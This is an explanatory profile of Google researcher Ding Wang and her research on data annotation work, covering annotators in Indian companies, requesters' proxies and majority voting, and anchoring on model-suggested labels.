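# Ding Wang: research on data annotation and the people who do it

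## Ding Wang's training, posts and collaborators

Ding Wang is a researcher at Google Research who studies data annotation, the work of labelling images, text or other data so that developers can train or test AI systems. She wants to know who produces the labels, under what conditions, and whose judgement ends up in the finished system. According to her Google Research staff profile, *Ding Wang*, she focuses on the labour that goes into producing data and how it affects AI systems. Her field is human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design better ones. Wang trained in interviewing people and watching them work, whereas a lot of HCI research consists of experiments and surveys.

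At least six other researchers publish in computing under the same name. dblp, a large computer-science bibliography, lists her papers separately under *Ding Wang 0006*.

### What a label records

Suppose a company wants to check whether its chatbot gives safe answers, so it asks ten people to rate one reply. Six mark it safe and four mark it unsafe. The company needs one label per reply, so it has to combine the ratings, which researchers call aggregation. A common method is the majority vote, which here records only "safe".

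Developers then treat that label as correct and call it ground truth. A model trained on it learns that the reply was fine, and a model tested against it loses a point for flagging the reply. Nobody who opens the dataset can tell that the vote was six to four rather than unanimous, or whether the four dissenters had something in common, such as their age, their religion or a nursing qualification.

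A majority vote filters out many of the errors raters make when they click the wrong button, skim the instructions or get tired. Unfortunately, it also filters out the rater who understood the question and disagrees. Developers can check raters against gold labels, which experts usually set, but the value of that check depends on who the experts are and why their view should prevail.

Annotators, called raters in some papers, may be freelancers who take single tasks on an online platform or employees of a company that labels data for clients. In both cases, a requester commissions the labels and sets the instructions, so a label can reflect the requester's view of the task as well as the annotator's. Wang has studied both requesters and annotators.

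### From smart cities to hospital wards

Wang came to annotation from other subjects. Her earlier background was in management science and design ethnography, according to *Ding Wang*, a Lancaster University profile from her student years. Design ethnographers study people by spending time among them, to work out what to build. At Lancaster she joined the HighWire Centre for Doctoral Training, which combined computing, design and management and required each student to work in at least two of the three. She chose computing and design.

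Her doctorate was about smart cities, a loose term for cities that run services on sensors, networks and data. For *Not A Dashboard, Not A Sandcastle* (Wang, 2018), she interviewed residents of cities with smart-city projects under way, and experts who had led or worked on such projects. She asked the residents what they expected of a smart city and what they wanted for their own city, and the experts about policy, democracy and who gets to produce knowledge about cities. She concluded that the smart city continued older attempts to install information technology in cities, with data gathering and connected devices added, and was not a new approach to urban problems.

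For part of her thesis, Wang and two HighWire colleagues reviewed the technical literature on smart cities and found residents largely missing from it. In the few exceptions, researchers had asked residents to help design technology that academics, companies or governments had already conceived, and had used a narrow set of methods such as focus groups and surveys. This criticism looks, in hindsight, like an early version of one in her research on annotators, that people whose knowledge a system needs get little say in what it is for.

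Wang then became a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research India in Bengaluru, where she worked on health care and the future of work. She published two papers from this work at CHI 2020, the main academic conference in HCI. For the first, she spent ten days observing a fertility clinic in Gansu, in north-west China. In each treatment group, two nurses handled about 170 appointments in a morning, with less than five minutes for each patient. To compensate, they ran patient groups on the messaging app WeChat.

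Patients liked the groups and helped one another in them, with advice on doses, spare medicine and a good deal of encouragement. But Wang, Kale and O'Neill (2020), in *Please call the specialism*, were mostly interested in the work that the groups made for nurses. One nurse reported more than 10,000 messages a day. WeChat had no filter for messages addressed to a particular person, so the nurses asked patients to type an @ sign, which stands out among Chinese characters, and scrolled through the stream looking for it. They did this over lunch and at home in the evening, off duty. (The title is their stock reply to anything too complicated for chat.)

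Wang and colleagues designed a better interface, with a separate tab for @ messages and ready-made replies. They chose not to propose a chatbot to answer patients because they thought good care depended on nurses knowing how their patients were doing. They also wanted hospitals to count messaging as part of the job and to set aside staff and hours for it. The work is based on a short visit to one clinic. The interface remained a mock-up because WeChat does not let outsiders extract data from group chats. The conference gave the paper an Honourable Mention, according to Microsoft Research.

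Naveena Karusala of the University of Washington led the other study, which involved five weeks of observation, 15 interviews and three focus groups at a 450-bed hospital in South India. The hospital barred staff nurses from using phones on shift, but they all belonged to WhatsApp work groups, so they read instructions and training material at home. *Making Chat at Home in the Hospital* (Karusala, Wang and O'Neill, 2020) calls much of this invisible work, meaning work that an organisation depends on but does not recognise.

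Karusala and colleagues found that chat reinforced the hierarchy among these nurses, whereas earlier research on hospital doctors had found that chat flattens it. Senior staff issued instructions, and junior nurses mostly posted "Ok akka", where "akka" is a respectful form of address meaning elder sister. An official app would protect patients' data better, but the hospital would then be openly asking nurses to work outside their shifts.

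Both papers use a style of ethnography that looks closely at how people get ordinary tasks done, and both cite Mark Rouncefield, one of Wang's three doctoral supervisors, on the method.

### Google Research and the turn to annotation

A nurse hunting for @ signs and an annotator outlining cars in photographs arguably have a fair amount in common, since an organisation relies on each of them, barely counts what they do, and gives them little choice of tools. In October 2021 Wang helped to organise a workshop at a conference on computer-supported cooperative work. In *The global labours of AI and data intensive systems*, Catanzariti, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2021) invited to the workshop people who study the human work of sorting data and training AI systems, much of which takes place in poorer countries, far from the companies that get the credit.

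By March 2022 Wang was at Google Research in Bangalore, where she co-wrote *Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022), which reports on interviews with annotators in Indian companies. The same year she worked on a study of instant loan apps in India led by Divya Ramesh. It examined how loan platforms' power over financially stressed users affects whether anyone can hold the platforms' algorithms to account.

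*Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, 2023), a plain-language summary of the annotator study, lists her as a senior researcher in Google's Responsible AI group. Her later papers give Atlanta as her base. She explained how her research fits together at Georgia Tech, also in Atlanta, in February 2024. In *Whose Responsibility?* (Wang, 2024), she objected that people tend to treat annotation as "simple, standardized and even low-skilled". She countered that view with interviews with annotators and requesters, observation in annotation centres, and a study of how raters' backgrounds affect the labels they give.

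### Collaborators

The csauthors bibliography lists at least 35 papers under *Ding Wang* from 2018 to 2026. Nearly all have co-authors, and many list someone else first. Author order shows whose projects these were, though it is only a rough guide to who did what.

Nithya Sambasivan was Wang's colleague at Google Research in Bangalore and the last author on both 2022 studies from India, one on annotators and one on loan apps. Both studies are about AI from the perspective of people with little power over it.

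Alex Taylor, then co-director of the centre for HCI design at City, University of London, had begun working on data labelling in India before he and Wang published together. *Dr Alex Taylor calls for an ethical approach to data labelling* (City St George's, 2021) describes how he and the Aapti Institute, a Bangalore organisation that had studied labelling start-ups there, were pressing for protection of the industry's workers. Taylor helped to organise the 2021 workshop and then wrote with Wang on almost every aspect of the subject. Their joint papers include *Making Data Work Count* (2024), which Srravya Chandhiramowuli led.

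Shivani Kapania led the 2023 study of what AI practitioners think about annotator diversity, with Taylor and Wang as co-authors. Kapania and Wang also co-authored a February 2026 paper about the "illusion" of ground truth, which Sheza Munir led.

The statistical side of the work comes largely from two other co-authors. Lora Aroyo led the DICES dataset, which keeps many people's safety ratings of the same chatbot conversations, along with details of who the raters are. Vinodkumar Prabhakaran led GRASP (2024), a framework for analysing whether disagreement among raters follows social group lines. In the invented case above, that would mean analysing whether the four people happen to dissent or do so because of something they share.

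Mark Díaz is a co-author on both of those projects and on more interpretive ones. He is second author, after Wang, on a 2025 paper about how annotators judge the safety of AI-generated images. Wang and Díaz also argued in 2025, with Rida Qadri and Michael Madaio, for "thick evaluations" of how AI systems represent cultures.

Wang sat on the committee for Annabel Rothschild's doctoral thesis at Georgia Tech, which the committee approved on 2 April 2025. She was the only committee member from a company. In the thesis, *Safe from the Start*, Rothschild (2025) examined how data workers' critical perspectives could improve the datasets used to train AI. Wang and Rothschild had published together in 2024 on the practices of requesters.

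### Work in 2026

Wang was still at Google Research in September 2026, and her papers from that year range well beyond annotation. One of them, *Designing Around Stigma* (Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues, 2026), returns to health care and chat apps. The team built a chatbot to answer young women's questions about menstrual health in Lahore, Pakistan, where the national curriculum leaves out sexual and reproductive health and many families treat the subject as shameful.

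The team began with six workshops for 30 students at a public women's college. The students wanted something that ran on WhatsApp, because phone companies subsidise data for it, and that understood Roman Urdu, which is Urdu written in Latin letters. The chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant passages in a fixed collection and a language model writes its answer from them. A gynaecologist curated the collection for this chatbot. After a one-week pilot, 13 women used the chatbot for two weeks and sent 403 messages.

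The users asked the chatbot about myths, and about symptoms that others around them had dismissed as normal. They often checked its answers with other people or on Google. Whether they thought of it as male or female affected how freely they asked, because of religious ideas about concealment. It also handled some local health beliefs poorly. A two-week study of thirteen users can show how such a tool fits into someone's life, but not whether it improves anyone's health. Wang helped to build this chatbot six years after declining to suggest one for the clinic in Gansu. The nurses in Gansu were already answering questions, whereas many of the women in Lahore had nobody they could comfortably ask.

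Wang also contributed to "Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation", in the Extended Abstracts of CHI 2026. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system misbehave, to find its faults before others do.

The most recent of these projects examines how candid researchers are about the limitations of their own work. Since late 2022, the big conferences on language technology have required every paper to include a section on its limitations. In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) gathered these sections from 16,067 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at two such conferences, ACL and EMNLP. Compliance was high. Of 15,944 papers accepted under the rule, 95 had no dedicated section, and 50 of those discussed their limitations elsewhere in the text.

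There was too much text to read by hand, so Thaeprasit and colleagues used a language model for most of the annotation. The model split each section into short units and assigned each unit one or more codes from a list, which began with 18 kinds of limitation and 7 kinds of other content. When no code fit, the model could propose a new one. It then grouped similar proposals and recommended what to do with each group, and the team decided whether to add a new code, widen an existing code, merge the proposal into an existing code or reject it. They went through this cycle four times, moving forward through the years, so that the list could grow as researchers' concerns changed.

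To check the model, the researchers coded 150 papers themselves. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.644. Counting the model as another annotator gave 0.647, so the model differed from the researchers about as much as they differed from one another. The model was weaker at proposing new codes. When the researchers had agreed that a passage needed one, the model proposed a new code 60.6% of the time, used an acceptable existing code 35.2% of the time, and missed the point 4.2% of the time.

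An alpha of 0.644 also means that trained researchers working from a shared list of definitions often read the same paragraph differently. They discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus, which became the standard for judging the model.

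## Interviews and observation inside annotation companies in India

Before 2022, most researchers who studied annotators looked at freelancers on online platforms, who often earned little and got no benefits. Annotation companies seemed to offer better conditions, with a salary, a laptop, a pension and insurance. In *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang and colleagues asked how annotators fared in these jobs. Between December 2020 and July 2021, they interviewed 25 annotators in India, 10 industry experts who ran annotation companies or managed annotation projects in six countries, and 12 AI practitioners who depended on labelled data. They concluded that formal employment had brought some benefits, but that companies and their clients were gaining far more from the industry's growth than annotators were.

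### Engineers hired to draw boxes

All 25 annotators had studied engineering or technology. They said that companies would not hire anyone without such a degree, though Wang and colleagues had first suspected that the agency that recruited participants for the study had picked only graduates. One manager said the requirement was a quick way to check that applicants could read English and use a computer. Companies cared less about experience. One annotator said that companies avoided experienced people for long projects because beginners cost less.

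Applicants also took a coding test, which might involve writing a short program to tell whether a number is odd or even. Nobody in the study had to write code at work, but the test made the job look more technical. More than half of the annotators had expected the job to lead to engineering work in AI. One remembered an interviewer asking which self-driving cars he liked.

Most of them ended up labeling images for self-driving cars, drawing boxes around pedestrians and traffic lights or tracing the outlines of objects. New staff usually got two weeks of training on tools and procedures, with little about AI. Each project normally began with a few more days of training, but companies in a hurry skipped it, and people who joined midway learned by watching whoever sat next to them. Annotators also had to work out a lot for themselves, and one spent two weeks discovering the keyboard shortcuts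 in his company's software.

Annotators typically became quality checkers after about six months, but had few chances of promotion after that. Only 2 of the 25 had risen above senior quality checker. One had moved into data science, through online courses rather than his annotation work. Managers said that annotators typically stayed for 12 to 18 months. Some companies thought this turnover kept their workforce diverse, but Wang and colleagues pointed out that the same hiring rules would keep bringing in the same kind of people.

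I'd be careful with these career figures, as an agency looking for annotators will mostly miss people who have left for engineering jobs.

One manager guessed that about 10% of annotators could take up technical roles. The researchers suspected fewer, but 25 interviews are too few to determine the share. Fourteen of the 25 interviewees had more than 18 months' experience, so quite a few had probably moved from one annotation job to another.

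### From 30 images a day to 65

Companies often set the daily target by giving a sample of new data to several annotators and averaging what they finished, so slower annotators started out below the target. Once most of the team could meet it, the company raised it. One annotator had to label 30 images a day in one week and 40 the next, then 50, and finally 65. In an eight-hour day, that cuts the time for each image from 16 minutes to just over seven.

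The target could also be the same for easy and hard tasks. Drawing a box around a car is fairly quick, whereas semantic segmentation requires assigning every part of an image to a category such as tree, road or pavement. Corrections to the previous day's work did not count towards the total. Annotators usually spent eight to ten hours a day on tasks, and sometimes 12, and none were paid for the extra time.

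Companies then checked the work three times. A quality checker, who typically covered four or five annotators, went through every label. A senior checker looked at a random sample, and a project manager made a final check before delivery. By then accuracy was usually around 98%, though some companies demanded zero errors.

### How a client's rule becomes the right answer

In practice, an accurate label is one that matches the client's instructions, and these can change. One annotator labelled the grass beside roads, and the client rejected his work because it did not separate dry grass from gravel, though the original guideline had not asked for this. Dry grass and gravel can be hard to tell apart in a photograph, and the images covered all seasons.

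The annotator also thought the distinction was sometimes pointless. He explained that a self-driving car keeps at least 30 centimetres from any object it detects, so it would never reach grass or gravel behind a fence. Nobody followed up on his objection, and it was mistaken for laziness.

"Grass" was a correct label under the first guideline but became a mistake after the rejection, although the picture had not changed. Checkers then enforce the new rule, the corrected images count as accurate, and a model trained on them learns the client's distinction as ground truth. The study gives only the annotator's side, so the client may have had a good reason for the distinction. Still, the company had tested the annotator's technical ability before hiring him, then made no use of it when he questioned a label.

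The AI practitioners knew very little about who labelled their data or how. Only one of the 12 worked at a company that regularly told annotators how their labels had improved its model. Wang and colleagues argue that formal employment made annotators less visible to clients than platform work had, because company managers now handled contact with clients. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), the review Wang co-wrote of research on ground truth, describes workers in poorer countries who fear losing their pay, and so suppress their own views and guess what the requester wants.

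Most of the 25 annotators, including the man who lost the argument about grass, were still fairly positive about the job. They knew that AI systems depend on labelled data and were proud to provide it. One woman loved a video project because she got to see snow. Companies encouraged this pride in their recruitment, but the annotators were right that the models would not work without them. Their pride also helps to explain their frustration, since people who care about getting a label right will mind being told to follow a bad rule.

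Wang and colleagues want companies to offer annotators a career path, with relevant training and some exposure to the AI systems they help build. They also want employers to specify the skills annotation requires instead of relying on degrees, and developers to document working conditions along with their datasets. They do not say who would pay for these changes. All 12 practitioners named quality and cost as their top two concerns, so a company that spent more on its staff might well lose clients unless it could show that its labels were better.

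### What observation adds

Wang and colleagues did their earlier interviews over video calls, so they could not watch people work. *Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), which Wang co-authored with three others, draws on in-person fieldwork. Srravya Chandhiramowuli did the fieldwork and spent 160 hours at two Indian annotation centres over four week-long visits between June and August 2022. She sat with annotators as they worked and talked to them at lunch and on the bus. She also spoke the local languages, whereas the earlier interviews were in English.

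The study is about "total countability", the assumption that managers can run everything in annotation by counting it. At one centre, nearly 100 annotators supported cashierless shops, where cameras and sensors track what customers take and software bills them automatically. When the software failed, an annotator in India had to step in almost immediately. The client paid for a fixed number of people and decided each week how many it wanted on each shift. The night shift was usually the largest, because North American shops were busy then. In a sample roster for 96 people, the staffing demands let 11 people take Monday off but only 6 take Sunday off. Annotators could swap days off if their manager agreed and each shift still had enough people.

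Managers counted tasks as well as people. One team leader told annotators to complete at least 25 items an hour and log them in a spreadsheet before they could go to lunch. An hourly target did not work for the shops, where an annotator might get 6 tasks in one hour and 20 in the next, so managers there used average handling time, the average minutes spent on each type of task. They compared it with a baseline agreed with the client and marked the result green or red. These baselines can be very tight. In *How is Data Work for AI Counted (and accounted for)*, Chandhiramowuli recalls a manager who called six seconds the "industry standard" for drawing a box around an object.

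Managers combined the counts into a performance score from 1 to 4, covering productivity, accuracy and "goodwill". For goodwill, they considered whether someone was compliant, flexible and helpful to teammates, and how often they asked for time off.

Teams negotiated the targets with clients. A team would try out a new task for about an hour and propose its average speed to the client, who could refuse it. In one mapping project the team proposed 50 tasks an hour and the client expected 60 to 70, which would cut the time for each task from 72 seconds to 60 or less. Managers could push back, but they also wanted more work from the same clients. One centre had started with a team of five for a large corporation and, ten years later, had more than 1,500 annotators on that client's projects. A senior manager also pointed out that an hour's trial is a poor guide to how fast people can work when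 they do the same task every day.

Chandhiramowuli saw some work that did not fit the counts. When a shopper came in with three children who kept grabbing things from the shelves, several annotators worked on one bill, each following a different child through the video, but the system could credit only one person per task. Annotators also often tilted their screens towards a neighbour to ask for a second opinion.

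In another project, an annotator could not tell whether a product was a film or a video game. Her colleagues were unsure too, and one advised her to skip it because they would get a lecture if their accuracy dropped. The client needed human judgement for such cases because its software could not settle them, but the scoring system gave annotators a reason to skip them.

This also matters for anyone who later combines the labels, because a majority vote is most informative when people judge separately. If annotators consult each other or skip the hard cases, they will appear to agree more than they did. The study does not show how often this happened, because the researchers were more interested in how people made sense of their work.

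Chandhiramowuli and colleagues conclude that counting lets clients control annotation from a distance and pushes people to behave more like machines. They want to end the use of counts to punish annotators, and to draw on what annotators know, since someone who has spent months or years with a dataset may be the best person to notice what is missing from it. In her shorter article, Chandhiramowuli also calls for worker representation and stronger regulation.

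They are less clear about what should replace the targets. Some counting is useful. A client that pays for round-the-clock support needs to know that enough people are on shift, and team leaders used low hourly counts to spot broken software. Their case is much stronger against targets that clients can impose and that then determine how managers rate annotators.

### Access and bias

Most of the annotators in the interview study worked on self-driving cars, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people in other fields, such as medical imaging, might have different experiences. They recruited through agencies and interviewed during the pandemic, when about a third of the annotators had lost a job. The timing may have made the work seem less secure than it would in a normal year.

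For the observation study, the researchers signed a confidentiality agreement with the company that ran the project work, and its senior managers helped choose the five projects they followed. A company would presumably prefer to show visitors its better teams, so conditions elsewhere could be worse. Career prospects at the centres looked better than the interviews would suggest, because many team leaders and managers had started as annotators. Rapid growth may explain some of these promotions, since new teams need leaders.

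The interview study's three authors all worked at Google, a large AI developer, as did Wang on the second study. Both papers are very critical of clients' power, so this affiliation probably didn't make them lenient toward clients. A more likely problem is that annotators who hoped for a career in AI sounded more enthusiastic when they spoke to Google researchers. That enthusiasm would be harder to keep up in front of an observer for days.

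### Annotation jobs since 2022

AI now does more of the simple labelling. *Annotating with care, for care* (Guanqin He, 2026) reports that Sama, an annotation company, has promoted a tool that it says could cut human effort by 80%. But the global workforce is still growing, and much of the work remains tedious and temporary (Yang, *An AI job boom?*, 2026). Short contracts and psychological stress are also common in Africa, where *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa in an Era of Digital Apartheid* (Pidoux and Tighanimine, 2025) found data work in 43 countries.

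The best evidence for comparison comes from China. *Global data empires* (Wu, Muldoon and Xia, 2025) draws on 192 interviews and fieldwork at 11 sites between 2019 and 2024. Chinese companies often send annotation to centres in poorer inland cities, which they may run jointly with local governments. The annotators there are mainly middle-aged women, people with disabilities and vocational-school interns, a very different group from the Indian engineers.

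Yet company-owned centres in China can reach 97% to 98% accuracy, Wu wrote in 2026 in Sixth Tone's *Behind China’s AI Boom Are Computer Rooms Full of Rural Workers*. This is only a rough comparison with the 98% in India, since the tasks and checks may differ. Still, it suggests that the work doesn't require an engineering degree and that Indian companies ask for one because they can.

The Chinese jobs are insecure too. Orders come in waves, and when there are none, local governments pay people 50 yuan (about $7) a day to attend training, partly to keep them from leaving before the next wave. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent nine months doing fieldwork in China for *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training*. They found that clients' demands for accuracy created a lot of hidden work, which harmed annotators' health and reduced their income. This finding, from a separate team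 in another country, is close to what happened with the grass and gravel.

Automation could improve some of these jobs. Guanqin He describes an annotator who had to label sexually explicit audio while pregnant. It made her feel sick, but little other work was available, and she eventually had to take low-paid leave. Guanqin He argues that AI should filter the worst material first and leave the cases that need judgement to people.

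Some of the newer annotation work in India is more demanding. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) is a test of AI agents that operate computers, and 56% of its annotators came from India. The supplier generally looked for engineering graduates with coding experience for the technical tasks, which may well make sense. But 40% of the annotators in the non-technical group also had engineering degrees.

Other new work needs no degree. A woman in Chennai straps a phone to her head and films herself slicing mangoes to help train household robots. She earns 250 rupees, just over two dollars, for each hour of video, according to a June 2026 Hürriyet Daily News article, *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs*. Being paid by the hour of footage looks more like the old platform work than a job at an annotation company.

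Annotations still commonly go through several layers of checking. For *StarFlow* (2025), a project on converting workflow sketches into a form software can use, 24 annotators in India worked over three months for a commercial labelling company. Each annotation went through at least three stages of review. The researchers who commissioned the work report that pay was above fair market rates. But clients may not know about unpaid overtime or how a company sets its daily targets, so finding out whether those have improved would take new interviews or observation.

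## How AI developers choose annotators and handle disagreement

Requesters decide who labels their data and what to do when the labels conflict. Wang has co-written three studies of these decisions, two based mainly on interviews and one on a review of other people's research.

For *A hunt for the Snark*, Kapania, Taylor and Wang (2023) interviewed 16 and surveyed 44 people who build AI systems in universities and companies. They wanted to know whether these developers considered annotator diversity and whether they acted on it.

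### Why developers rarely plan for diversity

Most survey respondents agreed that annotators' backgrounds affect dataset quality, but few considered background when recruiting. In a plain-language summary, also called *A hunt for the Snark*, Wang (2023) explains that developers often selected annotators by language or location and rarely looked for relevant experience. A team building a hate-speech filter might therefore hire Hindi speakers in India without checking whether any belong to the groups the posts attack.

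The developers had practical reasons. Most relied on outside suppliers to find annotators and knew little about the people who did the work. Legal limits and privacy concerns made it hard to ask annotators about themselves. Annotators were often in distant time zones, so when labels conflicted close to a deadline, developers resolved the disagreement themselves. Some also worried about exposing annotators to harmful content, and a team that deliberately recruits from the groups this content attacks will be showing them the worst of it.

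An annotation pipeline also takes a lot of effort to set up, and teams would generally rather spend their money on a larger dataset or a better model. Teams in new fields wanted a working product first.

Developers also needed results they could repeat. Suppose one group rates a chatbot, a different group rates the next version, and the score rises. The company can't tell whether the chatbot improved or the second group was more lenient. Strict instructions and a single correct answer per item make the scores easier to compare.

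Kapania and colleagues think that these barriers rest on a belief that labels can describe the world neutrally, which they call "representationalist thinking". Developers told them that many tasks have definite answers and that training can make annotators objective, and blamed disagreement on poor guidelines, ambiguous tasks, or annotators' lack of knowledge or motivation. Even the few developers who had recruited a varied group of annotators hoped that combining their views would produce a neutral model. The researchers draw a parallel with Teil's work on wine-making, in which mechanised measures of quality displace people's own judgement of a wine.

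The interviews are good evidence that developers hold this belief, but weaker evidence that it drives what they do. A developer who calls a task objective and also has no budget for a varied group of annotators has given two reasons for not recruiting one, and nobody has tested whether developers would choose differently if one of those reasons were removed.

It is unclear what requesters do when annotators' background information is easy to get. The crowdwork platform Prolific can supply a group of Americans that matches the adult population by age, sex and ethnicity, and Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited such a group for *Bias in the Loop*. In Wang's next study of requesters, only 5 of 52 had used Prolific, while 46 had used Amazon Mechanical Turk. Price or habit could explain the difference as easily as a belief that labels are neutral.

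The belief is also roughly right for some tasks, such as copying a number from a table. The survey is too small to give precise percentages. Even in a random sample of 44 people, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

### Approval scores and trick questions

Mechanical Turk is an online marketplace where requesters post small tasks and know almost nothing about the people who take them. For *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 52 requesters in the United States to study how they cope with this. Of these, 38 used such platforms for research and 14 for commercial products.

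A proxy, in this study, is a test or requirement that stands in for knowledge of the worker. Requesters use some proxies to decide who may take a task and others to decide whether to accept the result. The main ones that Rothschild and colleagues describe can all mislead:

| What the requester wants | What the requester checks | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent English | Native-speaker filter, or country | Shuts out fluent speakers who learned English later or live elsewhere |
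| A good record | Approval rating, with cut-offs of 95%, 98% or 99% | Falls when other requesters reject sound work |
| Experience | Past tasks, with minimums of 50, 100 or 1,000 | Counts tasks of any kind |
| Honest effort | Time taken, typing, patterns in the answers | Skilled people work fast |
| A correct answer | Match with the majority or with the requester's own labels | Counts an honest minority view as an error |

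The cut-offs varied so much because most requesters had taught themselves, picking up methods from colleagues, web searches and YouTube. Only three had received help from the company running the platform. One requester who wanted annotators from Britain, Australia and the United States posted tasks during working hours there, then tried to guess people's "ethnic background" from how they wrote. Another made attention checks (questions meant to catch people who aren't reading) so hard that workers called the requester an "evil genius".

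Twelve requesters estimated themselves how long a task should take, and only three timed a pilot with actual workers. When requesters treat speed as a sign of cheating, one who has drawn a few practice boxes around cars may well reject the work of someone who draws them all day and finishes in half the time.

Requesters worried a lot about "bad actors". They blamed workers for poor labels but rarely wondered who had produced the good ones. Rothschild and colleagues found no interview in which a requester described an individual worker as good. Some academics resented people who took part only for the money, even though the tasks were paid. Eleven requesters set pay by picking a figure that felt right, such as 50 cents.

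Still, some people on these platforms click at random to get paid, and a requester with thousands of submissions can't get to know every worker. Some proxies also seem to work. One requester calculated that it was cheaper to pay much more for workers with "Master" status, which Amazon awards for a long and successful record, because their results were so much better. Another stopped using the status after reading that ordinary filters would find the same people.

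Rothschild and colleagues argue that proxies damage datasets and are unfair to workers. They make a good case that the proxies are inconsistent and often measure the wrong thing. But they did not compare labels collected with and without proxies, so the size of the damage is unknown. Dropping a crude proxy could also make the data worse if nothing better replaced it.

The interviews have limits too. Rothschild and 51 graduate students conducted them for a course at Georgia Tech and found some participants through their own networks. The team kept 52 of the students' 87 interviews. Participants described their own behaviour, although they also spent about ten minutes walking the interviewer through a real task, which makes it harder to gloss over what they did.

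The paper proposes shared standards for proxies, independent audits, and a say for workers in designing the tests. It also recommends that requesters explain their criteria, pay workers for time spent on qualification tests, and let them appeal rejections. Payment and appeals look like the easiest changes to start with because a platform could simply require them. Universities and conferences could also set conditions for the many requesters who are researchers. Auditors would need access to records that companies may not want to share.

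### When annotators disagree

Some requesters treated the most common answer as correct and rejected submissions that differed from it. A worker whose submission is rejected loses the fee and some of their approval rating. An annotator who honestly disagreed with the majority on one task in 25, and was rejected each time, would have a rating of 96%, too low for a requester who demands 98%. The majority vote would remove this person's view from a few labels, and the lower rating would then keep them out of other datasets altogether. The interviews don't show how often this happens, and at least one requester accepted nearly everything.

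It is hard to tell careless annotators from ones who disagree, even with well-designed checks. For an experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) wanted check questions that anyone who understood the task would get right. In the main part of the study, they used four questions on which 13 or 14 of 15 people had agreed. Annotators failed these checks 11.6% of the time, which is about what ordinary disagreement would produce, since one or two of the 15 people (7% to 13%) had disagreed on each question.

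Recruiting a more varied group doesn't solve the problem if the requester then takes a majority vote. Suppose one person in five would call a chatbot's reply unsafe, and a company asks five people at random. The chance that a majority of them call it unsafe is about 6%. With 25 people, it drops to about 0.04%. More raters give a more reliable picture of what most people think, and make the minority view even less likely to become the label.

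*The Consensus Trap*, a review by Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), makes a broader case against this way of combining labels. They first released it as *Dissecting Subjectivity and the "Ground Truth" Illusion in Data Annotation*. They started with 30,897 papers from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025. They cut these to about 3,040 with a keyword search, then to 489 by screening titles and abstracts, and finally to 346 by reading the full papers. Three researchers then read the remaining papers for recurring themes.

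They object to treating annotators as "noisy sensors". If ten cheap thermometers give slightly different readings, the average is probably close to the real temperature, because there is one temperature and the errors tend to cancel out. Averaging is misleading when annotators disagree because they know different things or have different values.

Agreement scores can hide the same problem. If four of five annotators choose one label and the fifth chooses another, 6 of the 10 possible pairs agree. Removing the fifth annotator raises agreement to 100%, whether that person was clicking at random or was the only one who understood a slang term. In the second case, the score rises even though the data gets worse.

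The review overstates this when it claims that high agreement *requires* removing people or labels that diverge, because people also agree when a question is easy. The review also reports that majority votes typically default to a white, male, Western view. A majority vote reflects whichever view is most common among the annotators, so the default should depend on whom the company hires and how freely they can answer.

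One study covered by the review let developers choose the make-up of a simulated jury, and changing the jury altered 14% of decisions about toxic comments. That would be a lot of comments on a large platform.

The review shows that these criticisms recur in the research, but not how much harm majority votes cause, because its themes are the researchers' own reading of very different studies. The selection of papers also favours critics of current practice. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, supplied 53% of the original records but only 18 of the final 346 papers, partly because the team applied a stricter keyword filter to it. Five conferences that focus on people and society supplied 291. That focus makes sense for a review about annotators, but it makes the review less likely to include engineers who find that voting works well enough. Only 28.6% of the papers were mainly about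 subjective judgements such as toxicity and safety, where the criticisms are strongest.

### Checking a machine's labels

Increasingly, a model proposes the labels and people check them. This appeals to requesters because it saves time; Beck and colleagues write that work that once took weeks can take days. *The Consensus Trap* describes it as a step from labelling by people alone towards labelling by models alone. The reviewers worry about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. They also think superficial spot checks keep up an appearance of human oversight when the model is really deciding.

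Experiments by other researchers support the first worry. Schroeder and colleagues asked 410 annotators to label excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston, with five people on each excerpt. Some worked unaided, while others saw suggestions from a language model. The main experiment used 200 New York excerpts, mostly about Covid vaccines. In it, 40% of the labels GPT-4 suggested matched those chosen by a majority of unaided annotators. When annotators could see the suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not make them less willing to use them.

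The annotators felt more confident with GPT-4's help but were no faster. They averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without it and 66 to 79 seconds with it, though they also had to rate its suggestions, which may account for the extra time.

Unaided annotators found 4 excerpts in which people said they based vaccine decisions on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's text suggestions found 19. A researcher studying vaccine attitudes could draw quite different conclusions from the two sets.

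Showing annotators GPT-4's suggestions also made the model look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed labels and wrong ones. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. A developer who builds a test from labels made with a model's suggestions is partly measuring the model's agreement with itself.

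Since these questions have no agreed answers, the annotators may sometimes have been right to follow GPT-4. Beck and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using a task with correct answers. They asked 2,784 people to check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. People accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply the correct figure after flagging an error. Bonuses for good performance made no consistent difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and attitude to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or other demographic details.

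Annotation companies with tight targets should worry about that result, since every correction takes time an annotator could spend approving the next item. Neither experiment used these companies' staff, who get more training and may do better. Schroeder and colleagues also used models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes on factual tasks, so accepting their suggestions does less harm there. A better model doesn't help much on subjective questions, because a requester who wants to know what different people think still has to ask them before showing them the model's answer.

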